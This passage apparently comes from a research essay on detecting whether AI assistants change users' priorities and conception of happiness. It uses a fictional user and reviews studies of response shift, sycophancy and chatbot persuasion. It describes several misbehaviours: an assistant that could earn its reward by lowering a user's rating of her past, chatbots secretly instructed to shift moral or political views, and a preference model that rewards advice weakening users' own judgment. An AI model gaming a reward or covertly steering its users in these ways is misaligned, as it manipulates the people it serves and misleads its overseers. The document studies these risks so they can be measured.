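The quiet year is the better plan if the earlier conception gets a weight of 0.3, and the errands plan is better if it gets 0.5. No measurement of Ines could show which weight is right. Pettigrew says that the few firm constraints he finds on the weights are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. When he chooses for himself, he can at least set the weights by his own judgment. If a company set them for Ines, it would be deciding how much her past should count in her life, and it would have a commercial reason to favour the self who is pleased with its product.

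Ines could set the weights herself, but on the first day she would probably favour the conception she held then, and a year later she would probably favour the new one. Averaging her answers from the two dates would also require weights for those answers.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. A friend who wanted Ines to have more rest would probably have offered to do some of her chores before suggesting that she see less of everyone. The assistant had no reason to start with the errands plan, because it was trained on Ines's own ratings, which would have reached only 6.7 or 6.8 under that plan and rose to 7.7 under the one it chose.

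## Whether a happier person can be told from one who means something new by happiness

All the ways of judging Ines's year so far rely on knowing how much friendship, achievement and calm mattered to her at both dates, which the example supplied. A real developer might have only her two overall ratings, 6.3 at the start and 7.7 a year later. She could be happier by the same standard, rating her life more generously, or using "happiness" to mean something else.

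### Re-rating the past

In 1979 the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues reported on a course meant to make people less dogmatic. According to Vanier and colleagues, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it, yet interviews suggested that it had done them good. Howard's team suspected that the course had changed the standard by which people judged their own dogmatism. Someone who has just learned what dogmatism looks like may notice it in themselves for the first time.

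The then-test is a proposed extra measurement. After the course, participants rate themselves as they are now, and immediately afterwards they rate how they now think they were before it. Suppose a man rates his dogmatism at 4 before the course and 5 after it, but looking back, he says he must have started at 8. His original answers show him getting worse by 1 point, while the then-test shows that he improved by 3 points and that his standard moved by 4.

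If Ines remembered her old life perfectly, she would re-rate it at 5.4, the score it gets under her later weights, and the then-test would show an improvement of 2.3 points over the year.

The then-test always puts both ratings on the later scale. Howard's team had a reason to prefer that scale, because participants presumably understood dogmatism better after the course. But whether Ines understands happiness better after her year is in dispute, so a developer who uses the then-test has already chosen her later conception as the standard.

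An overall re-rating also can't show what kind of change took place. Health researchers usually read the gap between the original rating and the re-rating as recalibration, but Ines still uses the numbers the same way. If asked to re-rate each part of her old life separately, she would again give friendship 7, achievement 6 and calm 5. Her overall rating fell only because her priorities changed.

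The main objection to the then-test is that people may not remember how they felt. Vanier and colleagues describe a rival explanation, the implicit theory of change, in which people start from how they are now and work backwards, using their beliefs about how much they have changed. If they expect a course to improve a skill and it doesn't, they may decide that they used to be worse at it than they were. Ines might do the same after paying for an assistant for a year, and rate her old life low because she believes the assistant works.

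### How often health researchers find a change

Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 quantitative studies of response shift, nearly all of them involving people with a medical condition. In 130 of the studies (87%), researchers reported at least one shift. But most studies included many tests, and only 793 of the 4,868 tests (16%) detected one. The reviewers also accepted each research team's own judgment of whether a shift had occurred, whatever threshold the team had used.

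Most of the shifts were small. Recalibration effects were typically between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and effects for the other two kinds of change rarely exceeded 0.15. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and by convention an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. However, individual results ranged from zero to large, and an average can hide shifts in opposite directions. If half of a group becomes stricter and the other half more lenient, the group as a whole appears unchanged. Missing such shifts is a minor problem for a drug trial but a serious one for an assistant that serves one person.

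How often a shift was detected depended heavily on the method. The then-test detected one in 39% of tests. Structural equation models, which check whether the answers to a questionnaire fit together in the same way at both dates, detected one in 8% of tests, and in less than 4% of those for reprioritization or reconceptualization. In eight studies, researchers let patients name the areas of life that mattered to them, and about 68% of patients later changed the areas or the weights they gave them.

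These figures can't be compared directly, because some are percentages of tests and others of people. But part of the difference probably comes from the questionnaires. If a patient begins to care about something that a fixed list leaves out, their answers will barely show it. When patients make their own lists, they may name different areas on different days without having changed their minds.

Interviews give more detail. Of the 14 interview-based studies in *Response shifting*, ten reported evidence of recalibration, seven of reprioritization and eight of reconceptualization. For example, Beeken and colleagues interviewed people who had received stem cell transplants, and more than half said that different things now mattered to their quality of life. Work, money and a tidy home had become less important, while family, friends and small pleasures such as sitting in the garden had become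 more important. But these patients struggled to say whether their idea of quality of life had changed, and most of the researchers who looked for reconceptualization also had trouble identifying it.

Interviews can also reveal what ratings miss. Korfage and colleagues found that men treated for prostate cancer tended not to count urinary, bowel and sexual problems when they rated their health. The men readily described these problems when asked, but didn't regard them as matters of health. A researcher who had only the ratings would have thought the men were in better shape than they were.

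In one of the 14 studies, Schwartz and Rapkin tested what explains a then-test gap. They asked people with HIV to rate their quality of life, then to rate that same period again six months later. The two ratings differed by more than one point out of ten for 247 people, and by one point or less for 272. When asked about changes in how they thought about their health, some people in the first group described a change in their standards, but nobody in the second group did, so the gaps are not all noise. However, people in the first group also mentioned better or worse health, their treatment and their mental health, so a gap alone doesn't prove that someone's standard has changed.

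Psychiatric treatment is closer to what an AI coach does, because therapists often try to change how patients think. In *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) analysed symptom questionnaires from 206 Dutch outpatients, most with depression or anxiety. The patients completed them before treatment and again an average of about 19 weeks later.

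Carlier and colleagues examined how closely the answer to each question tracked the answers to related ones. After treatment, answers about hopelessness and suicidal thoughts tracked answers to the other mood questions less closely. They interpreted this as reconceptualization, in that patients seemed to treat suicidal thoughts as separate from depression. Answers to one question about physical complaints and one about cognitive problems tracked the other answers in their groups more closely, which they interpreted as reprioritization. They found no recalibration.

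Adjusting for these shifts hardly changed the estimated improvement in mood from treatment, which was 0.36 standard deviations without the adjustment and 0.37 with it. The finding about reconceptualization is fragile because it is an interpretation of correlations. Nobody asked the patients what they meant by depression, and the statistical model fitted their first set of answers poorly. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that every change in meaning ruins a measurement.

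Carlier and colleagues leave open whether such a shift is a bias to remove or part of the recovery the therapist was aiming for. Statistics can't settle that, for the same reason they can't show which anchor to use for Ines.

### Two readings of flat national happiness

Economists face a version of this problem with whole countries. At any one time, richer people tend to report higher life satisfaction. Yet in many countries average life satisfaction has stayed roughly flat through decades of economic growth. This is called the Easterlin paradox, after the economist Richard Easterlin, though some economists dispute that it exists.

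In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) compare two explanations for why people might report no more satisfaction as their incomes rise. One is the hedonic treadmill, in which people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they really do feel no more satisfied than before. The other is rescaling, in which people feel more satisfied but rate their lives more strictly, because the best life they can imagine has improved too.

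Let c be a person's circumstances and a their aspirations. Let h be the satisfaction they feel, and f the way they turn that feeling into a number. The reported life satisfaction LS is then:

Hedonic treadmill: LS = f(h(c, a))

Rescaling: LS = f(h(c), a)

On the treadmill, higher aspirations reduce the satisfaction itself. With rescaling, they reduce only the number.

Suppose Ines now gives a 3 for calm to a week that she would once have given a 5. On the treadmill reading, such weeks have become less restful for her, so the assistant has made ordinary weeks worse. On the rescaling reading, they are as restful as ever, but she rates them lower because she has now had better ones. The assistant's developers would badly want to know which is true, but they can't tell from her rating, because it would be a 3 either way.

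Prati and Senik explore what follows if rescaling is the explanation. They use polls since 1959 in which Americans placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible life for them. The pollsters also asked where people had stood five years earlier.

In 1959 people rated their lives at 6.58 on the ladder, on average. In 1964 the average was 6.81, but people then rated their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92. If they remembered correctly, they rated the same lives 0.66 lower in 1964 than they had in 1959 because they were using the ladder differently.

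Faulty memory could explain some of that 0.66 gap. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik surveyed about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and asked in the second survey how satisfied people had been at the time of the first. The remembered ratings were on average 0.12 lower than the original ones. A person's scale is unlikely to change much in two weeks, so Prati and Senik treated the 0.12 as memory error and assumed it stays the same over longer periods.

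That leaves 0.54 as a change in the scale. If the whole ladder moved up by that amount, the 1964 score of 6.81 equals 7.35 on the 1959 ladder. Prati and Senik linked such comparisons into a series that runs to 2008.

If the ladder moved up without changing length, American life satisfaction roughly doubled over the period. If instead the bottom stayed in place and the ladder stretched, satisfaction rose to about two and a half times its starting level, reaching 17.2 on the 0 to 10 scale of 1959. The uncorrected average rose by only 0.7 points, mostly when the data switched to a new survey. Income per person almost tripled over the same period.

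Prati and Senik expect the truth to lie between the corrected series, which assumes that people never adapt, and the uncorrected one, which assumes that they never rescale. They consider both assumptions implausibly extreme, so they don't conclude that Americans became twice as happy. They also admit that the two readings fit the same data and that no study has yet separated them.

### A pandemic, a war and a new baby

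The correction doesn't always raise the figures. In France and Germany, reported life satisfaction was unusually high in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. But people surveyed in Germany in 2022 rated 2020 as worse than the years before it. After the correction, life satisfaction fell in both countries in 2020.

Ukrainians' average life rating was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But people surveyed in 2023 rated their 2018 lives much higher than Ukrainians had at the time. Corrected for this difference, the ratings show a fall of about two steps on the ladder.

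These cases are evidence against the objection that people always remember the past as worse than it was. But they don't rule out Easterlin's explanation that people asked about the past recall their circumstances rather than their feelings, and judge those circumstances by what they want today. A Ukrainian who remembers sleeping through the night in 2018 could infer that life was better then without remembering how satisfied they felt.

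The findings about parenthood are the most relevant to Ines, because having a child changes what people care about. In German data from the 1980s, reported life satisfaction fell by 0.15 points around a birth, after accounting for changes in income, marriage, work and health. After the correction, it rose by 0.20 if the scale had stretched. If the scale had shifted, it rose by 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect also became positive after the correction in a British survey, which included only 28 births. Allowing more for faulty memory shrinks the effect and may make it negative.

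Prati and Senik add in a footnote that a birth can change what belongs in the best possible life, as well as how good a life has to be to earn a 10. A new father who can no longer picture a good life without his daughter may rate the year before she was born low. The correction would count the whole rise from that rating as a gain in happiness, even though part of it comes from a new idea of what happiness includes.

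There is some evidence that the corrected scores are better than the reported ones. In the German data, events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the change in corrected scores as in reported ones. In the British survey, corrected scores also agreed more closely with people's own sense of whether they had become more satisfied, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.34 for reported scores. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the corrected score already includes people's memory of the previous year, and the same memory probably shapes their sense of whether they have become more satisfied.

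People notice some changes in their own scales. When Prati and Senik asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years before, 42% said it was, 20% said it was lower and 38% saw no change. Developers could ask users the same question, though it would miss changes too gradual to notice.

### Whether a 7 stays a 7

The economist Mark Fabian calls the same problem scale norming, meaning that people use different scales to answer the same question at different times. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) points out that someone whose life is improving, and who would say so, might still give the same number every year. Sceptics often attribute the evidence for scale norming to bad memory. Fabian therefore designed two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, to make this explanation unconvincing, and he found evidence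 of scale norming in them.

Fabian and other researchers later conducted long interviews about how people answer such questions. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) presents the results as a reason not to take the scores at face value.

The philosopher Michael Plant is more optimistic. In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (2020), he starts from the idea that people who answer a survey want to be understood. A scale from 0 to 10 is vague and they can't consult each other, so they look for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose. Plant compares this to two strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a time or place. When the economist Thomas Schelling put that puzzle to students, the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station.

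Plant suggests that people settle on the lowest and highest levels anyone reaches in practice as the two ends of a happiness scale, and treat the steps between them as equal. A 7 would then mean much the same for different people and at different times. A later version, *The comparability of subjective scales*, reviews the evidence and concludes that the scales are comparable enough for practical purposes, though only tentatively, because there are still few studies.

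If Plant is right, large private changes of scale should be uncommon, because a person who drifted far from everyone else's usage would expect to be misunderstood. But the shared end points could still move for everybody at once, for example if living standards rose or most people came to rely on assistants. Plant also sets aside what people take "happy" to mean and assumes that they are all answering the same question, so his argument counts only against recalibration. Ines could use the numbers exactly as her neighbours do and still have different priorities from a year ago.

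Choices provide a check that doesn't depend on a rating scale. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports that patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties, describe moods close to those of healthy people. Yet when the researchers asked such patients to imagine having ten years to live, half would have given up 18 months or more to regain normal bowel function.

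That doesn't show that the patients were wrong about their moods. Loewenstein and Ubel argue that people also value things like meaning and abilities, which may have little effect on how happy they feel. A developer could likewise ask Ines how many quiet evenings she would trade for an old friendship. Her answer would reflect her present priorities, so it would show a change only if someone had asked her the same question at the start.

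### When the word itself changes

Most of this research follows people for a few months or years. Over longer periods, the meaning of the word "happiness" has changed too. Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues (2013) compared dictionary definitions from 30 countries and traced American definitions back to 1850. Across countries and periods, the most common definition was good luck and favourable circumstances. In American English, definitions based on inner feelings gradually replaced it.

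An American who called a family happy in 1850 might have meant that its harvests were good and its children had survived. Today the remark would more likely be about how the family feels. This is a clearer example of reconceptualization than most in the health studies, because the definitions are written down and anyone can compare them.

That evidence is about language, though, and a word can change its meaning while people go on wanting the same things. Americans still want good luck, even if they no longer call it happiness. An AI that learned only from the word could conclude that people's desires had changed when only the word's meaning had. It could also miss a real change in what someone wants, since Ines has changed her priorities but still uses the same words.

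### What each method can catch

For the health methods, the table mostly follows the account that Sawatzky and colleagues give of what each can detect.

| Method | Recalibration | Reprioritization | Reconceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rating the past (then-test) | Yes, if memory is sound | No | No |
| Describing the best and worst possible life at both dates | Yes | No | No |
| Naming areas of life and dividing 100 points among them | No | Yes | Yes |
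| Statistical models of questionnaire answers | Yes | Yes | Only among the listed questions |
| Interviews | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but people find it hard to describe |
| Prati and Senik's correction | Yes, unless feelings adapted instead | No | No |
| Comparing dictionaries | No | No | Yes, for a population over decades |

In the second method, people describe the best and worst lives they can imagine, and these become the two ends of their scale. Later they write new descriptions and rate the old ones on the new scale, where the old ones can fall below the bottom or above the top. If the best life Ines could imagine a year ago now rates only an 8, her scale has stretched.

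No single method covers all three kinds of change, so a developer would have to combine several. The methods that give the neatest numbers are the worst at handling reconceptualization.

### The records a developer would need

The standard questionnaires that Anderson and colleagues recommend would not be enough by themselves, because they record neither a person's weights nor their own list of what matters. Before Ines starts using the assistant, its developers would need to collect:

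- what she thinks happiness includes, in her own words, with 100 points divided among the parts
- a rating for each part, and her descriptions of the best and worst lives she can imagine
- a diary of several ordinary weeks, covering whom she saw, what she worked on and how she slept, with the ratings she gave each week at the time

They should collect the first two sets more than once over a few weeks, to learn how much her answers vary when nothing has changed. They can't reconstruct any of this a year later. An assistant that updates its picture of her every evening must also save dated copies, or it will overwrite the only evidence of what she used to think.

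The diary allows a better version of the then-test. At the end of the year, the developers could remove the dates from Ines's diary, mix the old weeks with recent ones and ask her to rate them all. She would be judging a record instead of a memory, although she would probably recognise some of the weeks.

If she still rated the parts of a typical old week at 7, 6 and 5 but now scored the week as a whole at 5.4 instead of 6.3, her priorities would have changed. If she gave its calm a 3 instead of a 5, either her scale or her experience would have changed, and the developers could not tell which from the diary. If her new list added something, such as being useful to others, the developers should ask her about it, because she may have valued it all along and not thought to mention it.

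They would need to measure memory errors among their own users wherever they still relied on recollections. Prati and Senik suggest asking how satisfied people were two weeks ago as well as a year ago, and warn against using their figure of 0.12 outside Western countries. In a South African sample they cite, the error was more than three times as large. Prati and Senik also tested their assumption that the error doesn't grow with time, and found that 557 Britons misremembered their income by about the same amount after two years as after one. But this may not hold for memories of contentment, which, unlike income, isn't recorded on payslips and bank statements.

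These records would show what changed. To find out whether the assistant caused the change, the developers would also need its logs, including every invitation it declined and the exact wording of every question it asked Ines about her happiness. They would need to compare her with similar people who had gone without an assistant. Someone other than the assistant should ask Ines the developers' questions.

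Developers should also keep the results out of the assistant's training. If they rewarded it for the difference between how Ines rates her current life and how she now rates her life a year ago, it could earn the reward by improving her life. It could also earn it by lowering her rating of the past, for example by reminding her every few weeks how exhausting the dinners were.

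## Whether AI systems change habits, expectations and self-understanding, and for how long

The choice of anchor matters only to the extent that AI systems change people. Ines, whose priorities changed a great deal in a year, is fictional. Studies of real users, lasting from a few minutes to eight weeks, have measured whom people confide in, what they expect from friends, which values they put first and how well they feel. As in the health studies, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations counts as small and 0.5 as moderate.

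### Whom people confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to talk about it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people did not get the kind they had chosen. After a five-minute text conversation, participants said which kind of partner they would choose in future. Of the 529 people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a human.

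The AI conversations explain little of that gap. People who talked to an AI came to think more highly of its emotional support, but about 68% of them had initially chosen an AI, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among those assigned to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Many participants had expected a stranger to judge them, but they rated their human partner as much less judgmental than they had feared.

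Participants also answered straight after the conversation. To look for slower changes, the researchers worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some had to discuss personal topics, others non-personal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. Before and after the trial, they all said whether they would choose an AI, and separately whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues.

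| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The non-personal group supports this, since its members also used ChatGPT daily for a month and their preferences barely changed. But the open-ended group moved almost as far towards AI as the personal group, although emotional support made up only about 10% of its conversations, compared with 43% in the personal group. A little personal talk may therefore be enough to shift preferences, although the open-ended group's drop in choosing humans was too small to distinguish reliably from the non-personal group's.

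The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis covers only the 981 who kept up with the tasks and surveys. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to leave. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it can't show whether the new preferences lasted. The researchers also relied on what people said they would do and didn't track whom they turned to.

Someone can start confiding in an AI without changing what they mean by happiness. A man may value friendship as much as ever and still find it easier at midnight to tell an AI about a bad day. But if his friends hear from him less, they may call less, and he could come to care less about friendship, as Ines may have done.

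### What people expect from each other

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied how flattery from an AI affects people's view of their friends and family. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. They then predicted how discussing the same problem with someone close to them would go. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

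A longer experiment followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had none. People who talked to the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They didn't spend measurably less time with other people or feel measurably less understood by them.

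People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by their AI, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. Using statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about 41% of the lower satisfaction to this narrower gap. They suggest that effortless understanding from an AI can raise the standard by which people judge human relationships.

That would be recalibration, and the clearest sign of it in these experiments is that participants rated their friends' company lower, even though they saw their friends as much as before and felt about as understood by them. As with Ines's 3 for calm, though, we can't tell from the rating alone whether people enjoyed the company less or rated it more strictly. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested another 1,099 people to see whether flattery turned them against those they were in conflict with, and found no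 sign of it after a single conversation.

The three kinds of AI did not differ in their effect on how good or bad people felt (their affective well-being), so a developer who tracked only moods would have missed the change in how users saw their friends.

The main comparison is between a sycophantic AI and a neutral one, so it measures the effect of flattery rather than of using an AI at all. The researchers chose topics where people were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery was most likely to matter there. The effect might be smaller in a typical month of use.

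In a final experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Developers who trained an AI on such choices would be rewarding the style that left people less satisfied with their friends.

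### Which values people put first

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) came closer to measuring reprioritization. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city. For each one, participants wrote advice to the person facing it, then completed a questionnaire about their own values. The questionnaire compares personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

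Participants encountered AI only with the second dilemma. Three quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to help people think, without promoting any value or recommending a decision.

Even so, the conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal values by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with reading the text. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for the group of values that includes achievement and power. People did not report caring much less about others. All three AI systems moved people in nearly the same direction, and people who rated the AI more favourably did not tend to move further.

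The third dilemma involved no AI and took about six minutes, including the questionnaire. By the end of it, the average shift had almost disappeared. The conversations had also taken a few minutes longer than reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the original effect.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot changed people's moral judgments and that the change was still there two weeks later. The researchers recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate, on a 9-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

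The chatbot argued for leniency with participants who had given a rating above 5 and for strictness with those who had given one below 5. Of the 53 participants, 47 returned after 14 to 16 days.

| Direction of the chatbot's argument | Before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| No moral argument (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

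The later ratings did not differ reliably from those given straight after the conversation, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings often drift anyway when people answer again. The control ratings could hardly reveal such a drift because their average was already near the middle. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out the possibility that drift alone explained the shift.

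The change was also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers also asked how severely each person should be punished, and those answers shifted less consistently. A person can decide that favouring a relative isn't so bad without changing their moral values as a whole.

### Why one shift faded and the other lasted

Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a conclusion, while the AI systems in Rahman and colleagues' experiment raised considerations and left the conclusion to the participant. Someone given reasons to think less harshly of the manager can remember those reasons two weeks later, but a conversation that happens to dwell on career opportunities may only bring ambition to mind for a while.

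Rahman and colleagues favour an explanation of this second kind. A recent experience makes some considerations easier to think of, and the effect weakens as time passes and other things take their place. A person's underlying order of values usually takes years to change. But they also cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to change particular values, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

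The experiments also used different questions. Teng and colleagues' participants rated the same acts they had discussed, so they could recall what they had concluded about each one. Rahman and colleagues' participants faced a new dilemma and then answered general questions about themselves. If Teng and colleagues had used new acts at the follow-up, the effect might have been much smaller.

Political persuasion is a useful comparison because the AI argues for a position there too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that after people in Britain talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to persuade them, 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained a month later. So open argument can have a lasting effect, although most of it may fade.

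Together, these results suggest that an AI changes people for longer when it argues for something specific. They don't establish this, because no one varied the AI's instructions while keeping the questions and participants the same.

Even a brief shift could matter to someone like Ines, who uses an assistant at the moment of decision. If it mentions how tired she has been each time it asks about a dinner invitation, she might give rest more weight for only ten minutes, but she would decline the dinner in that time. If that happened every week, her friends could stop inviting her even though her values never changed for longer than an evening. Rahman and colleagues tested a single conversation, so their results can't show whether repeated shifts accumulate.

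### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The longest of these experiments found very little change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those then had a single conversation with an openly persuasive one.

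Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that arrange them probably exaggerate the danger to democracy.

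This is good evidence against the idea that any chatbot with an agenda will gradually remake its users. It is also a reason for caution about Teng and colleagues' result, since their participants had to discuss exactly the acts that the chatbot was meant to change their minds about.

The result applies less directly to happiness. A chatbot can argue about an economic policy only when a user brings it up, which may not happen often. An assistant that runs someone's calendar deals with friendship, work and rest every day, and it can change the person's life without arguing for anything. But people may hold their idea of a good life more firmly than their view on an economic policy, which would make it harder to change. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters more.

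### Advice that changes behaviour but not well-being

People act on advice from AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice. The figure was still above 60% when the advice was about something serious. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the AI's suggestions.

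The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, mental health and life satisfaction into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed, and both had roughly returned to their starting scores.

Giving the AI personal information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personalized advice also led to slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than generic advice, but not higher than a chat about hobbies.

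These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. People also don't accept everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI over time, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

Luettgau and colleagues found that behaviour can change without any lasting change in well-being scores. This matters because Franklin and colleagues argued that people often come to like what they have started doing, so following advice could be the first step towards a change in what they value. Luettgau and colleagues didn't measure whether people's values changed. Scores could also have stayed flat because people's lives improved a little while their standards rose. The simpler explanation is that one 20-minute conversation did not do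 much for anyone's life.

### What happens in real conversations

Experiments control what people discuss, which makes them a poor guide to how often worrying conversations happen. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used an automated tool so that they could find patterns without reading users' private chats. They searched for three kinds of risk:

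- reality distortion, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs about the world
- value judgment distortion, where the user leaves moral or personal judgments to the AI
- action distortion, where the user leaves decisions or actions that depend on their values to the AI

Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health, which are the topics most closely tied to happiness. In some conversations, the AI labelled a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user wanted from it. In others, users had the AI write their romantic messages in full, over 50 or more exchanges. Some users who sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it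 wasn't me".

Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Possible explanations include changes in the models, in the kinds of people who gave feedback, and in how much they trusted the AI.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores an AI's answers during training. It sometimes gave the riskier answer a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The user ratings support the concern about rewarded influence, because they show real users approving of help that could weaken their own judgment. But people sometimes have good reasons to hand over a decision, so their approval doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

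The study is less informative about lasting change. To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over time. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a chat rarely shows what the user did next.

They define a person as disempowered if the person's judgments don't reflect that person's own values. This definition can identify someone whom an AI is pressing to adopt a view they don't hold. But it could miss someone whose values an AI had already changed, because judgments based on the new values would look authentic. By the end of her year, Ines could ask an assistant to decline every invitation, and in the conversation she would appear to be acting on her own values.

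### A trial that asks what people mean by happiness

None of these experiments measured what participants themselves think happiness is. Rahman and colleagues came closest, but their questionnaire covers a list of values that psychologists drew up in advance. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys the scales that researchers could use to study long-term use of AI. The well-being scales it describes measure how satisfied people are with their lives, or how much growth, meaning and purpose they have, but not which of these a person counts as happiness.

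A year-long trial could add that question. Researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups:

- The rating group would use an assistant that developers kept training on users' own happiness ratings.
- The task group would use the same assistant, but developers would train it only on how well it completed the tasks people gave it.
- The control group would get no assistant, though researchers would record any other AI its members used.

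If people's ideas of happiness changed more in the rating group than in the task group, the reward for high ratings would be the likely cause. If they changed equally in both groups, but more than in the control group, the change would look like a side effect of having an assistant. The assistant should not show people their ratings, because seeing a score could by itself change what they value.

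Participants would list the parts of happiness and weight each one, as Ines's developers would need her to do, twice before the trial and then every three months. Interviewers who didn't know which group a participant was in would decide whether, for example, "peace" on one list meant the same as "calm" on another.

A simple measure of how far someone's priorities have moved is half the sum of the changes in their weights:

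D = ½ Σ |wᵢ(later) − wᵢ(earlier)|

Here wᵢ is the weight of part i, which is 0 in any list that leaves the part out. For Ines, D = ½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5, so half her points moved. Comparing the two lists from before the trial would show how large D gets when nothing much has happened. Because D counts movement in every direction, opposite changes in different people would not cancel out. The researchers would also need to check whether points had moved towards whatever the assistant could supply most easily.

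The dated diaries and re-ratings described in the previous section would help separate new priorities from new standards. The diaries could also show whether people saw their friends less, which would be better evidence than asking whom they would choose to confide in.

After a year, the researchers would withdraw the assistants for three months and then ask everyone again. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about influence assumes that the AI can cause a permanent change. If people returned to their old priorities without the assistants, that assumption would look doubtful, at least for changes produced within a year.

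Roughly 390 people in each of two groups would have to finish the trial for it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction. About 16% of the AI users in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment didn't complete all their conversations, and Shi and colleagues could analyse only 39% of the people they enrolled. A year-long trial might therefore have to start with well over 2,000 people. Detecting an effect as small as the covert political chatbot's would take about 13,600 people in each group. Simulated users would be cheaper, but their designers decide how easily they change.

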